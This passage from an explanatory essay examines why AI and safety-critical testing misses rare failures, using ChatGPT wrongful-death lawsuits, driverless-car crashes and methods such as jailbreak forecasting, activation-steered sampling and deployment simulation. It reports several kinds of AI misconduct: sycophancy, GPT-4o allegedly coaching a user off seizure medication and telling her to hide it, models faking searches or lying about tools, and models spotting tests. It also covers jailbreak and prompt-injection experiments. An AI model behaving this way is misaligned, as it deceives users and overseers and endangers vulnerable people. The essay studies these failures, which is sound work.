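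Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight states filed complaints on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing.

The best-known private case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's denial, in which the company blames any harm on his misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have caused his death.

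Foreseeability is close to the first of the four questions, whether the failure was already known. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. It didn't say when it learned this, and a court may need to know whether that was before or after April.

In another case, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking the drug that controlled her seizures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' claims that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

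According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, The New York Times reviewed the daughter's chats and found that she had expressed concern about the taper plan at least 158 times. No court had ruled on the parents' claims when the report appeared. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model that the company no longer offers.

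Judging the tests requires knowing the order of the messages in Wan's chats. If GPT-4o wrote the schedule the first time she asked, a single question about stopping epilepsy medication could have exposed the fault. If it first referred her to a doctor and wrote the schedule only after a long exchange, it would have passed that test.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the consumer app. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised death after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If the allegation is true, a later model failed in a similar way, months after OpenAI began testing long conversations. Focal News mentions three sessions in which ChatGPT kept returning to the same ideas, but that isn't enough to tell whether the length of the conversations mattered.

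No one disputes that the deaths in these private cases occurred, and in some cases the chat logs have reached journalists or the public. Claims that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, or that a better test would have prevented them, remain unproven.

### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for pedestrians outside crossings.

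When Uber's software finally detected that a crash was imminent, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in the delay to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms.

Hitting a pedestrian is the most obvious failure a driverless car can have, and hitting one who is crossing away from a marked crossing is not a rare variant, since most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from junctions. A trial on a closed road, with a dummy and a bicycle, could probably have exposed the problem. But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The crash happened during testing, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did, so Uber was relying on the operator to catch whatever its earlier tests had missed.

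A driverless Cruise car's crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 comes close to being a rare but severe variant of a known failure. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

In a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Cruise said its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually sensible and is dangerous only if someone is under the car. Cruise estimated that, without a repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

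By the rule of three, a developer would have to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering such a crash. But once someone has thought of a person under the car, the developer can simulate it as often as they like. Engineers knew long before 2023 that a car can misjudge a collision, but the recall notice doesn't show whether Cruise had ever simulated this form. The car had already stopped when it began to drag her, so the missing response made her injuries worse.

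Waymo's failures around school buses were more frequent and, according to early reports, less harmful. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025 a video showed a Waymo driving around one in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign weren't visible from there.

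The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses during a single school year. Waymo recalled roughly 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to change their software. The district reported that some of the violations happened after Waymo first updated the cars in November. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

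One school district counted this failure 20 times in a few months, so it wasn't rare. It was also already known, because the traffic law describes it. Waymo said at the time that none of the incidents had involved a collision, which leaves no injury to explain under the last of the four questions. But the failure could clearly be severe, because the law exists to protect children crossing the road.

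### Why it is hard to blame a missing test

The table puts the four questions to all five cases.

| Case | Was the failure known? | Did the tests leave it out? | Was it rare at the time? | Did the omission cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | No | Harmful replies, but no injury traced to them |
| Long conversations | In general; unclear when OpenAI learned of this form | Perhaps in part | As a share of users, but not in absolute numbers | Alleged in court |
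| Uber | Yes | The design did; the tests are unclear | No | Possibly, along with the operator's inattention |
| Cruise | In general | Unclear | Yes | The fault did; a missing test is unproven |
| Waymo and school buses | Yes | Unclear | No | No collision by early 2026, according to Waymo |

Only OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives a clear answer in the second column. Companies rarely publish their full evaluation suites. Georgetown Law says OpenAI has not disclosed the benchmarks it uses internally to decide when to release a model, how the April update scored on its safety tests, or what score it required.

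Without those records, an outsider can't tell whether the tests missed a failure or the company knew about it and released the model anyway. Incident reports seldom help, because they describe what a product did and how the company repaired it, not what the company had tested beforehand. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins is an exception, since it identifies a kind of exercise that the company's tests had never included.

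Outside reviewers with private access can sometimes identify what a developer's tests missed. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught.

Testing a preserved copy of a model may not show how it behaved for users. ChatGPT's answers depend on the model, its system message (standing instructions) and what it remembers about the user, and they also vary by chance. In its longer account of the April update, OpenAI mainly blamed changes in training. But Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A test without that message might have underestimated the problem.

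Deaths among users don't prove much by themselves either. If a chatbot had 500 million users and they died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be 45,000 such deaths annually even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising or lowering that rate by 1% would change the total by 450, which national statistics probably wouldn't show. Investigators therefore have to work from individual chat logs, where they can see what the model wrote but not what the person would have done otherwise.

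The coordinated lawsuits may produce more evidence, because the families can demand OpenAI's internal documents, including records of its tests. Those records could still stay private if the parties settle or the court seals them. A verdict might not establish whether the tests left out these harms either, because under strict product liability the families would have to show that ChatGPT was defective and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI had been careless in testing it. The tests matter more to the negligence claims, where a jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have checked.

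## Which methods can find or forecast rare failures before release?

The methods available for finding rare failures partly determine what a reasonable developer would have checked. Some methods generate unusual cases automatically, so testers don't have to think of each one. Others estimate how often a failure will happen in use, even if it never happened in testing.

### Testing combinations of settings

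Many rare failures happen only when two or more conditions occur together. Suppose the maker of the leap-day pump lists four settings with three options each. That makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but the nine tests below include every possible pair of options.

| Test | Date the infusion crosses | What the nurse enters | Power | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary day | Rate | Mains | None |
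| 2 | Ordinary day | Finishing time | Battery | Pause |
| 3 | Ordinary day | Body weight | Switches over | Bag change |
| 4 | Month end | Rate | Battery | Bag change |
| 5 | Month end | Finishing time | Switches over | None |
| 6 | Month end | Body weight | Mains | Pause |
| 7 | 29 February | Rate | Switches over | Pause |
| 8 | 29 February | Finishing time | Mains | Bag change |
| 9 | 29 February | Body weight | Battery | None |

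The leap-day error occurs only when an infusion crosses 29 February and the nurse enters a finishing time, so test 8 exposes it. No smaller suite could cover all the pairs, because any two columns have nine pairings and each test covers only one of them.

If the error occurred only on battery power, all nine tests would pass, because test 8 runs on mains power. Covering every set of three options takes 27 tests. The method reduces the number of tests much more for products with many settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of 34 on/off switches, which have about 17 billion combinations. A set of 33 tests can cover every combination of settings for any three switches.

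In 2004, Kuhn of NIST and his colleagues Wallace and Gallo compared several sets of fault reports. The table shows the share of faults that needed no more than a given number of conditions to occur.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
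| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are a good argument for testing pairs and triples of conditions, but they cover only faults that someone had already found. A fault that needs seven conditions at once may not have happened yet. Every fault also counts equally in the figures, so the 3% of medical-device faults that testing pairs would miss could include the most harmful ones.

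Combination testing also covers only the options that testers list. If the pump maker had listed only ordinary days, month ends and year ends, no combination would have included 29 February. The method can miss failures that depend on the order of events, too. The Smiths Medical syringe pumps failed only after a specific sequence of events, which a table of settings doesn't capture.

### Programs that search for failures

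In *fuzzing*, which needs no list of settings, one program feeds another huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watches for crashes. In 1990 Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random characters to almost 90 standard Unix programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of them on every version of Unix they tried. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that makes the program run code it hasn't run before, then alter that input further, so they gradually reach parts of the program that purely random input would almost never reach.

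Fuzzing takes little effort because a crash can be detected automatically, without a correct answer to compare against. It suits faults like CrowdStrike's read past the end of a list. But the leap-day pump never crashes, so a fuzzer would miss its fault unless the maker supplied a second calendar program for comparison.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulation for the most likely way to make a system fail. The search program controls disturbances, such as sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres. It earns points for bringing the system closer to failure and loses points for improbable disturbances. In 2015 Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used it on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. It was significantly better than random simulation at finding near-collisions, and the ones it found were more likely to occur in practice.

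Penalising improbable disturbances helps because a search without that penalty might keep finding absurd cases, such as a pilot who does the worst possible thing every second. But the search can use only the disturbances in the simulator. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the alerts that a false sensor reading sets off, and a search in the same simulator would have left them out too.

In *automated auditing*, a second model does much of the work of testing a language model. It may write scenarios, play the user, or read large numbers of answers and flag anything suspicious. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Bloom, as measuring how often and how severely a specified behaviour appears across generated scenarios.

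There is little evidence on how many new failures such audits catch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that an audit of simulated conversations would have found "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period they studied, and it was fairly common. One success in one attempt is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 1 in 20 new failures would still have a 5% chance of that result.

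### Forecasting from near misses

A developer who has tried 1,000 jailbreaks without success can still learn from each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it works on a given attempt. One might work once in 8,000 attempts and another once in a billion, though both would almost certainly fail if tried only once. Anthropic's forecasting method uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how likely the worst query is to succeed when users send many more.

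The method first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. For a probability of 1 in 8,300, −log p is about 9.02 and the score is about −2.2. The score rises with p, and every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line through the scores can't produce an impossible forecast.

The next step is to rank the scores. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest score represents roughly the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. For one common type of distribution,

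log S = a × score + b

where S is the share of queries that score at least that high. The method finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n queries, it sets S to 1/n, solves for the score, and converts that back to a probability.

If the fitted line has a score of −2.6 at 1 query in 100 and −2.2 at 1 in 1,000, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.4 to the score.

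| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.2 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.8 | 1 in 420 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1 in 58 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 1 in 15 |

In this invented example, the worst query in the test works about once in 8,300 attempts. Among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that works about once in 58 attempts.

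The same line can forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen danger level. It can also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one answer in the deployment shows the behaviour. If each query has elicitation probability pᵢ and receives one answer, the aggregate risk is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), which can be high even when every pᵢ is small.

### How accurate the forecasts were

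Anthropic had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

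The average error in forecasting the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A forecast like this can help a developer decide where to look harder, but it isn't precise enough to justify a release on its own.

Sampling 100 answers can't measure a probability of 1 in 8,300, so in most of the tests the researchers calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick, but it ignores every other way to give the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

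The forecasts were also useful for finding failures. With a fixed budget, a developer can have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive model write fewer but better ones. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the worst attacks differed by more than a factor of 100.

These experiments forecast failures across at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set contained. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating a million-fold. Anthropic thinks the method could reach such scales but has not been able to check, since that would require testing at that scale.

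### When the test set lacks the dangerous kind of query

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test set can contain no queries of the most dangerous kind. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (ICML 2026) shows that the forecast is usually too high but can be too low when the test set lacks these queries.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which uses the same method and similar experiments, divides the forecast error into parts. One part is random noise, which tends to make the forecast too high. The forecast treats the highest of 1,000 scores as about a 1-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale that score is on average rarer, so the fitted line rises too steeply. Another part arises when the true pattern bends away from a straight line, and it can push the forecast either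 way. If the test set misses a rare and dangerous kind of query, the forecast is lower.

In the earlier chatbot example, parents give a child's weight in pounds in 1 of 10,000 conversations, so a test set of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from parents using kilograms, and a line fitted to those scores could not reveal the problem with pounds.

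Schwarzer and Niekum designed a game to create this kind of gap. They gave a small model a secret password and told it not to reveal it, then tried to extract the password with ordinary jailbreaks and a few much stronger ones. The strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had roughly an 87% chance of containing none of them. As the game's design intended, the forecast was usually too low.

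They also found the problem in prompts from real users. They took messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050. An offensive first word isn't a severe harm, but the same error could cause testers to miss one that is.

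Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training can also make the model fail more often in the test, since that is one way to make a low forecast accurate. Training without a safeguard against this reduced the error but raised the highest chance of revealing the password from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, both the error and that chance fell. The training needs large sets of queries that include the dangerous kind, so it doesn't help a developer who hasn't thought of that kind of query.

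### Making rare failures common

Forecasting requires good estimates of each query's elicitation probability, which can take thousands of answers per query. *Importance sampling* reduces that number by sampling answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting the estimate for the change.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 times. A developer who samples 500 answers has only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. An altered copy of the model gives the same harmful answer once in ten times, so 500 samples from it contain about 50. Since the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give that answer, the developer counts each harmful answer from the copy as a thousandth of a failure. The 50 answers then add up to 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or 1 in 10,000.

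In practice, harmful answers vary, and each is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made their unsafe copies by *activation steering*. They recorded the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added some of it to the model's activity while it wrote its answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

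Their results also show how much testing can miss when it samples only one answer per question. They gave models 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Gaikwad tested in other languages, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74% of the questions produced at least one answer that an automated judge classified as harmful.

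Some of that increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of the questions would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Results for other models range from 18% to more than 99%, so a constant error rate can't explain all of them.

Rewording a question can expose failures that repeating it would rarely find. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every question. They estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to one question about once in a million times, but 19% of the time for its most dangerous paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer a user who words the same request differently.

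Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases also forecast the worst cases among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. Forecasting the worst cases is easier for paraphrases of familiar questions than for new kinds of questions.

This method requires examples of the failure and access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, remove the need for examples by training the copy towards the failure with a signal that rewards partial progress. Their method produced usable estimates for events as rare as 1 in a billion. In their simplest setting, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. But they tested it on small models and on artificial events whose true probabilities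 they could check, such as certain words appearing in the text. Nobody has shown that the method can measure a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer from a leading model.

The altered copy can also miss part of the failure. If a model can give dangerous advice in five ways and the copy has learned only one, the estimate may look stable but be much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This matters most for agents with access to real systems.

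Outsiders seldom have a company's model weights, so Eshra and colleagues use only prompts and answers. They score answers for severity, keep the prompts with the worst answers, and vary those prompts to find even worse answers. To estimate how likely the most severe answers are, they multiply the fractions of prompts that pass each severity level. If a tenth pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third, the probability of reaching the third level is 1 in 1,000.

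Researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would write extremely long answers. They generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words, which look little like real users' messages. They warn that the results allow comparisons between models but aren't estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

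### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get realistic test queries is to take them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. Other models grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. After release, the same graders check real conversations, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

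The simulation used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with details that could identify users removed. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of messages that had previously made models misbehave, were correct 54% of the time.

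Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, across three releases. For two of the releases, the researchers made the predictions after release. When smaller changes are included, the simulation made 20 correct predictions out of 27 and the older tests made 16.

Three of the six misses by the older tests involved extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the tests' extremism prompts, so the tests predicted no change. In real use, the rate of unsafe answers on this topic rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6.

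Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

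The simulation predicted the sharp rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, worse than assuming that the previous rate would continue. Across all 20 categories, it was no better overall than that assumption. It did better in 11, but its average score was slightly worse. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8. Forecasts are most useful for categories that change this much, but nobody knows before release which ones will.

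Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. Even when they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have been easy to forecast, the results differed from real use. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the difference they suspect caused most of the problem.

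The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts in April, after the model's release but before looking at the results. They therefore could not have fitted the forecasts to the results, but the revised forecasts don't show what the company would have known on the day it decided to release the model.

Replaying conversations helps with models that behave differently in tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of those simulated by replay and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

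However, the simulation regenerates only one answer, and the earlier answers come from the old model. If the new model would gradually lead a user into danger over 50 messages, having it write only the 51st in the old model's conversation might not show it. Williams and colleagues say that regenerating several answers in a row didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, but those estimates covered all conversations, few of which may involve this kind of failure.

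Replaying an agent's work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with OpenAI's internal coding agents, another model simulated the tools' responses instead. Given the original conversation, the code and records of earlier responses, it did this well enough that a model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance.

Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones. Forecasts from 100,000 public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. That accuracy is surprisingly good given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

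Sample size still limits the detection of the rarest failures. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI's researchers searched about 700,000 real answers for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They calculated that the search would probably have caught anything that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 answers, assuming that their audit notices any new behaviour that appears ten times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for measuring how often a behaviour occurs at about 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests and targeted analysis for rare, severe risks.

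### What testers must know in advance

All these methods reduce the need to guess the exact variant, but each still depends on something that testers provide.

| Method | What testers must provide | Example of what it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Combination testing | The settings, their options and the correct results | An option missing from the list |
| Fuzzing | Inputs to alter and a way to recognise failure, usually a crash | A wrong answer that causes no crash |
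| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, a definition of failure and the likelihood of each disturbance | A disturbance missing from the simulator |
| Automated auditing | Scenarios or conversations, and some description of bad behaviour | Harm that the auditing model doesn't recognise |
| Extreme-value forecasting | One behaviour, representative queries and their elicitation probabilities | A dangerous kind of query missing from the test set |
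| Importance sampling | A query, a judge, the model's weights, and examples or a training signal | A way of failing that the altered copy doesn't produce |
| Deployment simulation | Recent conversations and graders | Failures too rare for the sample, or new kinds of use |

In the example of the chatbot and the child's weight, combination testing would expose the error quickly if someone had listed units of weight as a setting. Importance sampling could measure how often the chatbot gets a question wrong, but only after someone had written that question with the weight in pounds. A forecast from 1,000 ordinary questions would probably miss the problem.

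Deployment simulation is the only one of these methods that would include the variant even if no one had thought of it. A million replayed conversations would contain about 100 in which a parent gives the weight in pounds, and about 50 wrong doses. But a grader looking for hateful content or dishonesty would pass a polite, confident answer with more than double the right dose. The developer would therefore still need to have thought of checking doses, though not of parents giving the weight in pounds.

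## Does adding the missed variant, or watching for it after release, close the gap?

The usual response to a failure is to add a *regression test*, which repeats the conditions of that failure on every later version. The maker of the leap-day pump would add a test that runs the 48-hour infusion across 29 February and checks its rate. The date calculation gives the same answer every time, so a pass means the new version gets this infusion right.

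Passing the regression test shows little more than that the software now handles the missed case. Suppose a programmer repairs the pump by adding a day whenever an infusion starts on 28 February of a leap year. The new test passes, but an infusion from 27 February to 1 March lasts 72 hours and the software still counts 48, so the pump runs at one and a half times the intended rate. Replacing the faulty table with a proper calendar routine would fix both infusions, but the regression test passes after either repair.

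A pass means even less when the chatbot's answers vary from run to run. If a later version misreads pounds in 1 of 10 conversations that mention them, a regression test that runs once will pass 90% of the time.

### Why old tests stop finding new faults

In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) described a *pesticide paradox*, in which every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't find. Programmers also learn from the bugs that tests report and stop making those mistakes, so a good test suite becomes less effective sooner. Beizer warned of companies that ship their best-tested version yet and see it fail worse than any earlier one.

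This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but the logic is sound. If developers fix every fault their tests find, the only faults left are the ones those tests miss.

Old tests are still useful. *ISTQB Foundation Level*, a set of study notes for a software testing qualification, points out that few old faults return when automated regression tests keep running. A developer should keep those tests but not treat a pass as evidence about new variants.

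### Does a repair carry over to related variants?

Developers can train an AI model against the test itself, and its score may then improve more than its behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise short training methods to reduce ten known failures in small models. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

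One of the failures was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving three teams of agents one benchmark each. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the team. On benchmarks the teams hadn't used, the winning methods made almost no difference on average.

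In the main experiments, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the combined score fell to zero if performance on any of them did not improve. Under this rule, the leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Even then, the highest-scoring methods didn't make behaviour much safer than middling ones did. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues had another model test the results in longer conversations and rate them, with lower ratings meaning safer behaviour. On prompt injection, the rating was 7.8 for one of the worst methods, 2.5 for a middling one and 2.1 for the highest-scoring one. On deception, the highest-scoring method did no better than a middling one. Four methods per failure are too few to show where the gains level off. The approach also needs a benchmark to work towards, and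 a very rare failure may not have one.

Repairs seem to carry over better when the new variant only changes the wording. *RESCUE* (2026) located the parts of two models that contributed to recurring reasoning errors, switched those parts off, and tested the models on reworded problems with the same reasoning structure. Accuracy rose for every type of error, by an average of 15.0 percentage points in one model and 46.2 in the other.

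A repair can also affect requests it shouldn't. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected harmful requests that particular models had answered. For each, they wrote 19 close variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless requests with similar wording or structure. They then tried to repair four small models with four kinds of activation steering. The models refused 18–40% of the harmful requests before the repairs and 58–96% afterwards.

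The table gives the results for one model, Gemma 4B, with its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU as a measure of general ability.

| Repair | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests not refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |

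AdaSteer and AST would score equally well on a regression test with only harmful requests, although AST made the model refuse most of the harmless ones. The MMLU score isn't a reliable check either. With CAST, it fell by only half a point, while the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose by 22 points. Regression tests for a safety repair therefore need to include harmless requests that resemble the original failure.

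All four methods strengthen a general tendency to refuse, so it isn't surprising that they covered many rewordings. These experiments don't show whether a repair would also cover the same failure in a different setting, such as the fifth message of a conversation. The prompt injection results are a reason to doubt that it would.

### Depending on more than one target

Chen and colleagues got better results when no single benchmark could determine the score. Similarly, a diagnostic test can have two targets, either of which is enough for a positive result, as in the tests Abbott and Roche redesigned after the Swedish chlamydia variant. If each target is missing from 1 strain in 1,000 and the losses are independent, only 1 strain in a million lacks both.

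Test designers have to choose targets carefully to make them independent. A test that combined Roche's original target with Abbott's would still have missed the Swedish strain, which lacked both. Adding a chromosomal target instead of a second plasmid target would have been safer.

A second target also removes the advantage a variant gains by escaping a test. A strain that loses one target still tests positive, so patients who carry it are treated like other infected patients. If the laboratory can read the targets separately, it can also notice the new strain when one target is positive and the other negative, before anyone is misdiagnosed.

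Testing for two targets produces more false positives than testing for one. If each target gives a false positive in 0.5% of healthy people, the two together give false positives in about 1%. The test also misses any strain that lacks both targets.

Adding one more date to the pump's tests, or one more variant to the *DPYD* gene panel, helps only with that date or variant. Safeguards such as the pump's flow limiter, or the uracil measurement that doctors can use instead of the gene panel, don't depend on a list of variants.

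### Releasing in stages

Developers can also watch for failures after release. In a *staged release*, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, looks for problems, and gradually widens the release. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rules to 1% of the affected computers first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million.

Crashes are obvious within minutes, but a rare wrong answer takes longer to appear. A chatbot might have a million conversations a day, with 1% of them going to the new version in the first stage of a release. If the failure occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, that stage would have to last about 30 days for a 95% chance that the failure happens at least once.

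The company must also measure the right thing. OpenAI's small trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did not, because it relied partly on users' ratings. The full release then took only two days, and rolling it back took about 24 hours. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it. Comments can reveal flattery that is hard to see in a count of thumbs-up ratings, but the volunteers may include few people in a crisis.

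Some variants can't appear in an early stage of a release. The leap-day pump could pass every stage of a release that runs from March to September, then fail in every hospital on the next 29 February.

### The first rotavirus vaccine

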